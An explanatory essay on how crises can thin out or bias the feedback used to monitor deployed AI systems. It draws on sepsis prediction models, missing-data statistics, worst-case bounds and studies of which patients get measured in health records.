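# How Crises Affect the Data Used to Oversee AI Systems

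## How do people find out whether a deployed AI system is working?

An AI system is deployed when people start using its outputs in real work, such as when a hospital acts on its warnings or a social media company acts on its classifications of posts. Monitoring means measuring the system's inputs, outputs and errors after deployment. Developers also test systems before release, but a test covers only the conditions its designers thought of, and the conditions of use keep changing. Whoever runs the system therefore needs feedback, which is any information about whether its outputs were right or harmful.

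Feedback comes in several kinds. An outcome label records what turned out to be true, such as whether a patient developed sepsis, so that someone can check an output against it. Official statistics serve as outcome labels for systems that forecast things like unemployment. A human review is a person's judgement of an output, given immediately or later. People can also appeal decisions about themselves or complain when a system annoys or harms them, and staff or outsiders who witness a failure may write an incident report.

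All of these sources of feedback depend on people's work, and in a crisis people may have little time for it. If feedback decreases just when a system starts to fail, its overseers will find out late. This decrease is a hypothesis, and some kinds of feedback may well increase in a crisis.

### One sepsis alert, from input to label

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that kills roughly 11 million people a year. Early treatment helps, but the early signs are easy to miss, so many hospitals run software designed to detect them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of one such program, a neural network named COMPOSER, at two emergency departments in San Diego.

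Every hour, software pulls the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the electronic record. COMPOSER uses these to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, or returns "indeterminate" if the case differs too much from its training data. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears the next time a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment has already started, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. The doctor may then order a blood culture and antibiotics.

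The sepsis label is assigned later. To count as septic, a patient must have had a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, ordered close together, and their organ function must have worsened by two or more points on a standard scale. The label is therefore reconstructed from what clinicians ordered and measured, and different definitions can label the same patient differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and got sepsis rates of 2.9, 2.0 and 1.2 percent.

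Feedback arises at several points along this path. The nurse's answer is a quick human review. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, and nurses answered all but 5.9 percent of them. The San Diego team then used the labels to make biweekly calculations of the model's sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flags) and positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct).

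Complaints are another source. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a warning model, BEACON, that clinicians in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern said kept going off just after patients arrived. The research team checked the logs of 212 admissions, found that 16.5 percent of all alarms fell within the first hour, and stopped passing those on to physicians, all within a three-month pilot. These alarms drew a complaint because they interrupted people, but a missed case of sepsis sets off no alarm, so there is nothing to complain about at the time.

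### Where the feedback gets lost

Some of the data needed to check a deployed system is never created. If nobody orders a culture or antibiotics for a septic patient, that patient gets no sepsis label. When the model and the doctors both miss a case, the statistics therefore count it as a correct negative. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit in its evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, which scores patients every 15 minutes and which 731 US hospitals use. The study also excluded between 9.8 and 30.1 percent of septic encounters, depending on the site, because those patients met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and without the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score.

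Nurses' answers have a similar gap, because they cover only patients who set off an alert. The San Diego team set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80 percent of septic patients, and earlier work had put its positive predictive value at that setting at about 20 percent. At those rates, 100 alerts would include roughly 20 real cases and 80 false alarms, and another 5 septic patients would set off no alert.

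Other feedback arrives late. A positive sepsis label requires four days of antibiotics, so it takes at least that long to arrive, and a team that checks performance at fixed intervals waits even longer. Some outcomes take months. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note that researchers who need to know about readmission within 90 days sometimes use readmission within 30 days instead. They warn that such substitutes add noise and can become unreliable over time.

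Acting on an alert can also change the outcome. Suppose a model correctly foresees septic shock, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the shock never comes. The record then shows a false alarm, so the better a model is at preventing harm, the less accurate it appears. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with clinicians who treated the patients a model flagged, sometimes successfully. The model's true accuracy stayed the same, but when its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40 percent and the measured positive predictive value by about 65 percent.

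Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that checking a model only on untreated patients is misleading, because doctors mostly treat patients with high predicted risk and those left over are disproportionately low-risk. Untreated patients can still reveal a *change* in the model's reliability at a given level of predicted risk under either of two conditions. Either the decision to treat patients with the same predicted risk is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated, or the gap between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time. Both conditions seem fragile in a crisis. If a full ward makes doctors ration beds or antibiotics, the gap changes, and a change in treatment could look like a change in the model's reliability.

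The distortion can also make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. The sepsis label depends partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates at their four health systems stayed in line with historical rates after the new model was introduced. This is somewhat reassuring, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the older version, so the study didn't compare alerts with no alerts.

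Finally, there may be records that nobody looks at. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

The review rate is the share of a model's outputs that anyone checks for correctness. The observed error rate is the share of those checked outputs that are wrong. It is a reliable guide to the true error rate only if the checked outputs resemble the rest, and each of the losses above is a reason to doubt that they do.

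### What changes in a regime shift

Models tend to perform worse over time even without a crisis. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures this decline for a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis than it would have in 2008–2010, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. People have much less time to notice a decline when it follows a regime shift, which is an abrupt, lasting change in the conditions a model works under, such as the start of a pandemic.

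It can take three forms. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

The mix of cases a model sees, P(X), may change while the relationship between X and Y stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the number of inpatients fell by 35 percent between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it. The model was very likely scoring a different mix of people from then on.

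The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), may change. Take a model that catches 60 percent of septic patients and correctly leaves alone 88 percent of the others, as the Epic model did at one of the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied. Its positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is:

positive predictive value = 0.60 × p / (0.60 × p + 0.12 × (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients with sepsis. Across the four systems p ran from 2.2 to 7.1 percent. At 2.2 percent the formula gives about 10 percent, and at 7.1 percent about 28 percent. So if sepsis became three times as common overnight, the alerts would look far more trustworthy. Meanwhile the number of missed cases per 1,000 patients would go from about 9 to about 28. Staff who judge the model by its alerts would see an improvement while the number of patients it fails tripled.

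The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), may change instead, so that the same readings mean something different. Fever is the standard example. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) points out that the relation between fever and sepsis is different in people with COVID-19 than in most of the patients on whom a widely used sepsis model was trained. A model that learned the old relation misjudges the new patients' risk of sepsis, even when their temperatures are measured accurately.

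Dolin and colleagues classify a change in how common the outcome is as "concept drift", their term for a changed relation between inputs and outcome. This makes sense because, by Bayes' rule, a change in P(Y) alone usually changes P(Y | X) too. Distinguishing a pure change in frequency from the fever problem is still useful for oversight, because the fever problem requires a new model, whereas a change in frequency may require only recalibrating the score.

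In a real crisis, different forms of data shift occur together. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on practitioners' accounts, that some shifts do no harm and some failures leave no detectable shift in the data. A hospital can monitor its AI system's inputs without knowing patients' outcomes, but to see directly that the relationship between fever and sepsis has changed, it has to know which patients turned out to have sepsis.

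### How well monitoring works at present

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field numbered NIST AI 800-4. The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the material into kinds of monitoring and into gaps, barriers and open questions.

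Two of the barriers to checking whether a system continues to work as intended apply directly to sepsis alerts and to many other systems. One is missing ground truth, another name for outcome labels. Participants lacked good datasets for measuring performance, and for language models there is often no reliable reference for judging whether an answer is correct. The other is that drift, a change in data or performance over time, is hard to detect. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"

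This evidence concerns what practitioners find hard and does not measure how often labels go missing or how much drift goes undetected. Rao and colleagues also rely on the paper by Dolin and colleagues for both barriers, so the two sources agree partly because one quotes the other. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a literature review from November 2026, again describes outcome labels as delayed, costly or unavailable. It mentions one workaround, in which a language model extracts substitute labels from radiologists' reports, but cautions that these labels may be wrong.

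NIST AI 800-4 does not study crises. Its participants discussed the pace of change, but they meant frequent product releases and fast-growing numbers of users. Its remarks on user feedback and incident reports also concern ordinary operation. It therefore shows that monitoring is poor in ordinary conditions, but not whether a crisis makes it worse.

### Four claims in one

"Oversight data thin out when failures matter most" sounds like a single claim. It has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

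- Errors rise. To show this, someone has to compare a model's error rate before and after the shift, with outcome labels of the same quality in both periods.
- Each error costs more. A missed case of sepsis may do more damage when intensive care is full, but an error rate cannot show that. It takes data on what happened to the people affected.
- Feedback falls in volume. This is the easiest part to test, by counting cultures drawn, reviews completed or survey forms returned.
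- Feedback becomes less representative. Counting is no help here. Someone has to compare the checked cases with all cases, ideally through a random audit, a check of outputs chosen by chance.

A crisis can change the volume of data without changing how representative it is, or can change the two in opposite directions. Users may file many more complaints during a crisis, but those users may be less typical than usual. A hospital may take half as many cultures but choose patients the same way as before, which makes the sample smaller but no more biased. Sometimes monitoring keeps working. Feng and colleagues applied their method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic using outcomes that hospitals had continued to record.

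The four kinds of evidence depend on one another. Showing that errors rose during a crisis requires labels from that crisis, and if those labels have become unrepresentative, the measured error rate may stay flat, or even fall, while the true rate rises. How misleading the measured rate can be depends on why labels are missing. The worst case is what statisticians call missing not at random (MNAR), in which whether an outcome gets recorded depends on the outcome itself.

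## When does missing feedback hide a rise in errors?

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs in a month and its overseers check some of them. For each output, let L be 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let R be 1 if someone checked it and 0 if not. Let X be all the logged information about it, such as the model's confidence score, the hospital ward and the hour. The overseers know R and X for all 10,000 outputs, but they know L only where R is 1.

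### Three kinds of missingness

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore why data are missing. Statisticians still use the classification that grew out of his answer. In monitoring, this classification concerns the probability that someone checks a given output.

Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if that probability is the same for every output:

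P(R = 1 | L, X) = P(R = 1)

A lottery that picks one output in twenty has this property.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if the probability varies only with things in the log:

P(R = 1 | L, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because reviewers can check some kinds of output far more often than others. Suppose a model has low confidence in 2,000 of its outputs, of which 30 percent are wrong, and high confidence in the other 8,000, of which 5 percent are wrong. The true error rate is 10 percent. If reviewers check a random half of the low-confidence outputs and a random tenth of the rest, they find about 340 errors in 1,800 checks, or 18.9 percent. That figure is far too high, but the rate within each confidence group is correct, so an analyst can recover the true rate by weighting the two groups by their real sizes.

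Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) if, among outputs that look the same in the log, wrong ones are still more or less likely to get a check than right ones:

P(R = 1 | L = 1, X) ≠ P(R = 1 | L = 0, X)

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites research showing that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post product reviews. In earnings surveys, by contrast, people with the highest and lowest earnings are the least likely to report them.

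In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentioned "missing completely at random" and that later writers used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors meant every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, disagreed about a dataset that had no gaps, although the chance of recording a value depended on the value. Heitjan counted the data as missing at random and Diggle did not. Diggle's sense is more useful for monitoring, because a hospital that happened to check every output in a quiet month has a reliable error rate for that month but no assurance that the next month's rate will be reliable.

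Whether labels are missing at random depends on what the log records as much as on what reviewers do. Suppose tired reviewers put off the hard cases, which are also the cases the model most often gets wrong. If the log has a field that captures difficulty, the labels are missing at random. If only the reviewer could see that a case was hard, they are missing not at random. A crisis is likely to give people new reasons for skipping a check, and the log will have no field for those reasons.

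Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study a version of this problem called selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans, and a hospital gets test results only for the patients it tested. Their method for estimating a model's error assumes that the decision depended only on recorded features, and that every type of case had some chance of having its outcome observed. They acknowledge that the first assumption can't be tested directly from the data. They also note that selective labels can look like a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a hospital that starts testing different patients may mistakenly conclude that the disease has changed.

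### A tripled error rate and a flat dashboard

In a normal month, 1,000 of the system's 10,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers check half of the wrong outputs and half of the right ones. They find 500 errors in 5,000 checks, so the observed error rate is 10 percent, the same as the true rate.

Suppose a crisis triples the error rate from 10 to 30 percent, so that 3,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers have less time, and they check 5 percent of the wrong outputs and 20 percent of the right ones. This can happen even if they don't know which outputs are wrong, because easy cases are quick to check and usually right. They therefore check 150 wrong outputs and 1,400 right ones, and the dashboard shows an error rate of 9.7 percent, slightly lower than before the crisis.

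Suppose instead that complaints trigger most of the checks and the two shares are reversed, so that reviewers check 20 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the right ones. They find 600 errors in 950 checks, so the dashboard shows an error rate of 63.2 percent, about twice the true rate of 30 percent. If they had checked 1,550 outputs chosen at random, they would have found about 465 errors, or 30 percent, give or take about two percentage points.

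| Month | True error rate | Wrong outputs checked | Right outputs checked | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 500 of 1,000 | 4,500 of 9,000 | 10% |
| Crisis, easy cases checked first | 30% | 150 of 3,000 | 1,400 of 7,000 | 9.7% |
| Crisis, complaints trigger checks | 30% | 600 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 63.2% |
| Crisis, checks by lottery | 30% | about 465 of 3,000 | about 1,085 of 7,000 | about 30% |

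Complaints can also produce a false alarm. If the true error rate stays at 10 percent but worried users complain more, reviewers might again check 20 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, they would find 200 errors in 650 checks, and the observed error rate would rise from 10 to 31 percent.

A short formula covers all these cases. Express the error rate as odds, meaning the number of wrong outputs for each right one. Then

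observed odds = true odds × (share of wrong outputs checked / share of right outputs checked)

A rise in errors doesn't show on the dashboard when the ratio in brackets falls by about the same factor as the odds of error rise. In the normal month the ratio is 1, so the observed odds are correct. In the crisis the true odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9, while the ratio falls from 1 to 1/4, so the observed odds stay almost the same.

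A rise in errors therefore remains visible if the bias is constant. If reviewers had checked wrong outputs a quarter as often as right ones all along, the dashboard would have shown 2.7 percent in the normal month and 9.7 percent in the crisis. Both figures are much too low, but the jump would have been obvious. A rise can be hidden when reviewers change which outputs they check, which may plausibly happen when working conditions change abruptly.

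Missing feedback can hide a rise in errors even when the number of checks doesn't fall. If reviewers complete 5,000 checks in the crisis, as many as before, but still check wrong outputs a quarter as often as right ones, they find 484 errors, and the observed rate is again 9.7 percent. A manager who monitored only the number of completed reviews would see no sign of a problem.

### The size of the gap

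The gap in percentage points follows from the definition of the observed error rate:

observed rate = P(L = 1 | R = 1) = E[RL] / P(R = 1)

Here E stands for the average over all outputs, and RL is 1 only for outputs that are both checked and wrong. The true rate is E[L]. Subtracting it gives

observed rate − true rate = (E[RL] − P(R = 1) × E[L]) / P(R = 1) = Cov(R, L) / P(R = 1)

because the expression in brackets is the covariance of R and L, a measure of how far the two go together. It is positive if wrong outputs are more likely to get a check than right ones, negative if they are less likely, and zero if there is no difference. In the crisis month, E[RL] is 150/10,000, or 0.015, the review rate is 0.155 and the true error rate is 0.30. The covariance is 0.015 − 0.155 × 0.30 = −0.0315. Dividing by 0.155 gives −0.203, which is the gap between 30 percent and 9.7 percent.

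The numerator has a simple form when outputs are either right or wrong:

Cov(R, L) = true rate × (1 − true rate) × (share of wrong outputs checked − share of right outputs checked)

The volume of review affects the observed rate through the denominator. If the difference between the two shares stayed at 15 percentage points but reviewers checked half of all outputs instead of 15.5 percent, the observed rate would be 23.7 percent, still too low but plainly higher than 10 percent. A low review rate therefore magnifies an existing bias but does not create one, because a covariance of zero divided by a small number is still zero.

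The formula assumes that every check is correct, but some are not. For example, septic patients whom both the model and the doctors miss are counted as correct negatives. This error is in addition to any that the covariance describes.

### Thin data and biased data

The identity is older than machine learning. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954, and rewrites it as a product of three factors:

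observed rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between R and L. Meng calls it the data defect correlation, and it measures data quality. The middle factor depends only on the review rate, f, so it measures data quantity. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of L. It measures how much outputs differ, and therefore how hard the estimation problem is. For the crisis month, the three factors are −0.19, 2.33 and 0.46, and their product is again about −0.20.

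Meng examines how much a large but self-selected dataset is worth, using the 2016 US presidential election as his main example. He guesses that the polls of the final weeks together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If Trump's supporters were 0.1 percentage points less likely than other voters to state their plans to a pollster, that would be a sizeable difference, because only one person in a hundred answers at all. The correlation between supporting Trump and answering would be about −0.005, and the 2.3 million answers would estimate his support no more accurately than a random sample of 400. An analyst who overlooked the bias would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when 5 points would be appropriate.

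His formula for the effective sample size can be applied to the 1,550 crisis checks:

effective sample size = (1 / (true rate × (1 − true rate))) × (f / difference between the two shares)²

With a true error rate of 0.30, a review rate of 0.155 and a difference of 0.15, the reviewed outputs estimate the error rate about as accurately as a random sample of five outputs would.

Small samples and biased samples therefore cause different problems. A small random sample gives an imprecise estimate, but the margin of error shows how imprecise it is. If the reviewers had checked only 100 outputs during the crisis, chosen at random, they would have expected about 30 errors and a 95 percent interval of roughly 21 to 39 percent, which clearly rules out the old rate of 10 percent. The 1,550 selected checks give a narrower interval of about 8 to 11 percent, but it excludes the true rate of about 30 percent.

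Doing more checks in the same way would not correct the estimate. If the system produced ten million outputs and reviewers checked the same shares, they would complete 1.55 million checks and still observe an error rate of 9.7 percent. The calculated margin of error would shrink from 1.5 percentage points to 0.05, but the estimate would be just as wrong. Meng calls a related result the Law of Large Populations. For a given correlation between whether an output is checked and whether it is wrong, the estimate's error grows with the square root of the population size, relative to the error expected from a random sample of the same size. In the 10,000-output example, the estimate's error is already 19 times the standard error of a random sample. Small samples give some protection because their intervals are wide enough that the interval around a moderately biased estimate may still include the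 true rate.

Even very high coverage can leave the observed error rate too low. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on COVID-era surveys, says that a 99 percent sample gives almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased, but that large samples short of that can easily mislead. In the crisis example, where the true error rate is 30 percent, reviewers who checked every right output and 85 percent of the wrong ones would cover 95.5 percent of all outputs and still observe an error rate of 26.7 percent.

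### Why the records cannot settle the matter

At the end of the crisis month, the overseers know that reviewers found 150 outputs wrong and 1,400 right, and that nobody checked the other 8,450. Many situations would have produced these numbers.

| Share of wrong outputs checked | Share of right outputs checked | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.2% | 1.5% |
| 15.5% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 30% |
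| 1.7% | 100% | 86% |

If the outputs were in effect chosen for checking at random, the true error rate is 9.7 percent and has not changed. If reviewers mostly missed the wrong outputs, the rate has tripled. No statistical test on the three numbers can favour one row over another, because every row fits them perfectly.

Adding more variables to the log does not remove the difficulty. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any missing not at random (MNAR) model fitted to incomplete data, there is a missing at random model that fits the recorded data equally well. A fitted MNAR model can be split into three parts: how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the recorded values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the recorded ones. The recorded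 data can be used to check only the first two parts, so the analyst can replace the third with a distribution that satisfies missing at random without changing the fit. Jiang and Ding call the missing at random assumption "untestable". Tests of it against MNAR do exist, but their results hold only if the analyst already accepts a particular MNAR model.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey whose true answer later became known. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend the vote. Staying at home would count as a no, so the aim was to estimate the share who would both attend and vote yes. Many people answered "don't know" to one or both questions.

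Treating every unclear case as a no gave 69.4 percent, and treating every one as a yes gave 90.4 percent. Analyses that assumed answers were missing at random gave 88.3 and 89.2 percent, while an earlier analysis that assumed they were missing not at random gave 78.2 percent. Dropping everyone with a missing answer gave 92.8 percent, which is above the possible maximum of 90.4 percent because some of the people dropped were already known to be a no from the one question they had answered.

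The plebiscite result was 88.5 percent, very close to the estimate that assumed answers were missing at random. Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for using that assumption in the main analysis. But this is one survey, and there is no particular reason to expect the people who told a pollster "don't know" to resemble the cases that an overworked reviewer skips. The researchers also needed the plebiscite result to know which analysis was right.

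Meng reaches the same limit by a different argument. Everyone in a sample has R equal to 1, so the sample cannot directly show how R correlates with anything else. If it could, the analyst could compute the error and subtract it. With an outside source of truth, such as an election result, the analyst can work out the correlation afterwards. Meng hopes that people's response habits are stable enough for one election to inform the next. An AI system's overseers could likewise estimate the correlation from outcomes that arrive late, but an estimate from normal times is a poor guide if the crisis has changed who does the checking and how.

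### What the worst-case bounds allow

Some conclusions need no assumption about the unchecked outputs. The economist Charles Manski developed a theory of what incomplete data can establish in such cases. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) starts from the principle that "data alone do not suffice" for inference. His approach is to report every value of the unknown quantity that is compatible with the data.

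The true error rate is a weighted average of the rates among checked and unchecked outputs:

true rate = P(R = 1) × observed rate + P(R = 0) × rate among unchecked outputs

In the crisis month, 1,550 of the 10,000 outputs were checked, and 150 of those, or 9.7 percent, were wrong. The error rate among the 8,450 unchecked outputs could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The true error rate for the month is therefore between 1.5 percent, if all the unchecked outputs are right, and 86 percent, if all of them are wrong and the total is 8,600 errors. The first and last rows of the table above show these two cases.

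The interval is 84.5 percentage points wide because nobody checked 84.5 percent of the outputs. Moving the unknown error rate among unchecked outputs from 0 to 1 adds exactly P(R = 0), the unchecked share, to the overall rate, whatever the reviewers found. Chen and colleagues rederive the result for ratings on a scale from 1 to M, where the width is (M − 1) × P(R = 0), and show that no narrower interval is valid without further information. The width does not depend on the number of outputs, so another year of equally patchy data would leave it unchanged.

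For the normal month, with half the outputs unchecked, the bounds are 5 and 55 percent. They overlap almost entirely with the crisis bounds, so on this evidence alone the error rate might have risen, stayed the same or fallen. To prove that the true rate in the crisis was above 10 percent, the reviewers would have needed to find more than 1,000 errors among the 10,000 outputs. That is over a third of the 3,000 wrong outputs, and they caught only a twentieth.

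A dashboard showing the bounds would still have been more useful than one showing only the observed rate. The interval would have widened from 50 to 84.5 points between the two months, while the observed rate barely moved. However, the interval widens only when the review rate falls, so it stays at 50 points in the variant where reviewers still check 5,000 outputs but select incorrect ones less often.

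Overseers can narrow the interval by adding assumptions, as in reweighting and sensitivity analysis, or by adding information, most directly by auditing a random sample of the unchecked outputs. Chen and colleagues do both by having a language model read the record of every case, including those with no rating, and score how well it went. The scores need not be accurate, but the method assumes that, among cases with the same true outcome and recorded characteristics, the score is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing.

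A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a language model flags 80 percent of the wrong outputs that reviewers checked and 10 percent of the right ones, and also flags 33.6 percent of the unchecked outputs. If its flags are equally reliable on both groups, the share w of unchecked outputs that are wrong must satisfy

0.80 × w + 0.10 × (1 − w) = 0.336

so w is about 34 percent, and the true error rate comes out at 30 percent.

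Chen and colleagues tested the approach on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, in which human annotators had rated customer satisfaction from 1 to 5. They simulated who would have left a rating by having language models play different customers. Using the scores narrowed the worst-case interval for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23.

That experiment used real ratings but simulated the gaps, and the key assumption could easily fail in a crisis. Hurried reviewers may catch blatant mistakes and miss subtle ones, which a language model would also find harder to spot. Suppose the model flags 80 percent of the wrong outputs that reviewers checked but only 40 percent of those they didn't. It would then flag about 20 percent of all unchecked outputs, and the same calculation would estimate the error rate at about 14 percent, less than half the true rate.

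## What do health records show about who gets measured?

In the crisis month worked through above, hurried reviewers checked wrong outputs less often than right ones. Hospital staff, by contrast, tend to order more tests for patients they are worried about, so a patient in danger usually has a fuller record than a healthy one. If staff keep doing this in a crisis, the claim that data become scarcer when failures matter most is wrong for at least one important kind of data.

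*Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions of this pattern. In informative presence, whether a patient has data at a given time carries information about their health. In the paper's example, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, while another has none because their pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it. In informative observation, the timing or frequency of measurements over a longer period carries information about how the patient's condition is developing. The paper gives the example of an intensive-care patient who had far more glucose tests than another, probably because the first patient's glucose was much higher and less stable.

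Such data are missing not at random, since whether a reading exists depends on what it would have shown. Sisk and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary missing data because nobody intended to take the second patient's blood pressure. The reading is absent because somebody judged that the patient seemed well, and an analyst can use that judgement.

### Sicker patients have fuller records

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how the ordering of a laboratory test relates to a patient's survival. They checked whether 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006 were still alive three years later. For each of 272 common tests, they first considered only whether the patient had had the test, ignoring the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the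 tests, or 86 percent. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 were associated with better survival and included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues next compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. They randomly picked one instance of each test per patient and made predictions either from the result or from the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests (68 percent).

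Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 percent, lower than that of patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally high (91.4 percent) or abnormally low (93.0 percent). Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill. Likewise, patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9 percent, while those with an abnormally high count after a gap of at least a year had a rate of 95.3 percent.

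The models in this study were deliberately crude, so the findings do not show that doctors could do without the test results. The hour of a test has an effect partly because inpatients have more of their tests in the early morning, and perhaps partly because certain measurements vary naturally over the day.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared how much data sick and healthy patients have in their health records. They sampled 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at three New York hospitals. Anaesthesia staff had graded each patient from class 1, a normal healthy person, to class 4, a person with severe disease that constantly threatens life. Because this grade is based partly on examining the patient, it depends less than most illness scores on how complete the record is. The researchers then counted the days in the preceding year on which each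 patient had any laboratory result.

Patients in class 1 had laboratory results on an average of 2.9 days, compared with 9.4 days in class 4. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, emergency status and type of admission, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Classes 3 and 4 together made up 30 percent of the patients but accounted for about 47 percent of the days with laboratory results, going by the averages. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore study a group that is sicker than the hospitals' patients as a whole.

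Rusanov and colleagues left out classes 5 and 6, which cover dying and brain-dead patients, so class 4 was the sickest group they compared. They also counted data from the full year before the anaesthetic, so their counts reflect long-term illness more than monitoring in an emergency.

Even in intensive care, where staff watch everyone closely, how often they measure a patient helps predict whether that patient will die. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) used records of 23,426 patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die within the next 12 hours. They scored their models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that used only how often staff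 took each measurement, and for how many hours they took none, scored 0.76. A model that used the patients' characteristics and measured values scored 0.85, and one that combined everything scored 0.86.

Factors other than illness also influence who gets measured. After adjusting for severity and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 9.65 temperature readings in their first 24 hours, compared with 11.70 for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients also had slightly fewer blood pressure readings. The severity scores used in the adjustment draw on recorded measurements, so patients who get fewer measurements may look healthier than they are, and the adjustment may understate the gap. Routine schedules also affect how often patients are measured. In the New York sample, patients in the category for pregnancy and childbirth averaged 6.3 days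 with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with diseases of the heart and circulation. Scheduled prenatal tests are a likely reason.

### Fuller records can still miss a model's errors

These studies count against the simplest version of the claim. Hospitals often record more data when patients are in danger, and some of that data helps with oversight. For example, a patient who is visibly getting worse is more likely to have all the data on record that the sepsis label requires.

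Staff measure patients they suspect are in danger. A doctor orders a blood count at 4 am because something already seems wrong. A septic patient who looks well may get no extra tests, and a model that uses the same record is also more likely to miss that patient. Suppose 100 patients on a ward have sepsis. Eighty look ill, and all of them get the tests needed to label them as septic. The other 20 look well, and only 5 of them get the tests. The model flags 80 percent of those who look ill and 20 percent of those who look well, whether or not they are tested. It therefore catches 68 of the 100, a sensitivity of 68 percent. Among the 85 with a label, it catches 65, so its measured sensitivity is 76 percent.

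Suppose a new disease changes how sepsis looks. Forty of the 100 patients look well, and the staff are too busy to test any of them. The model catches 48 of the 60 who look ill and 8 of the 40 who look well, so its true sensitivity falls to 56 percent. The hospital has labels only for the 60, so its measured sensitivity rises to 80 percent. The sickest-looking patients have complete records throughout.

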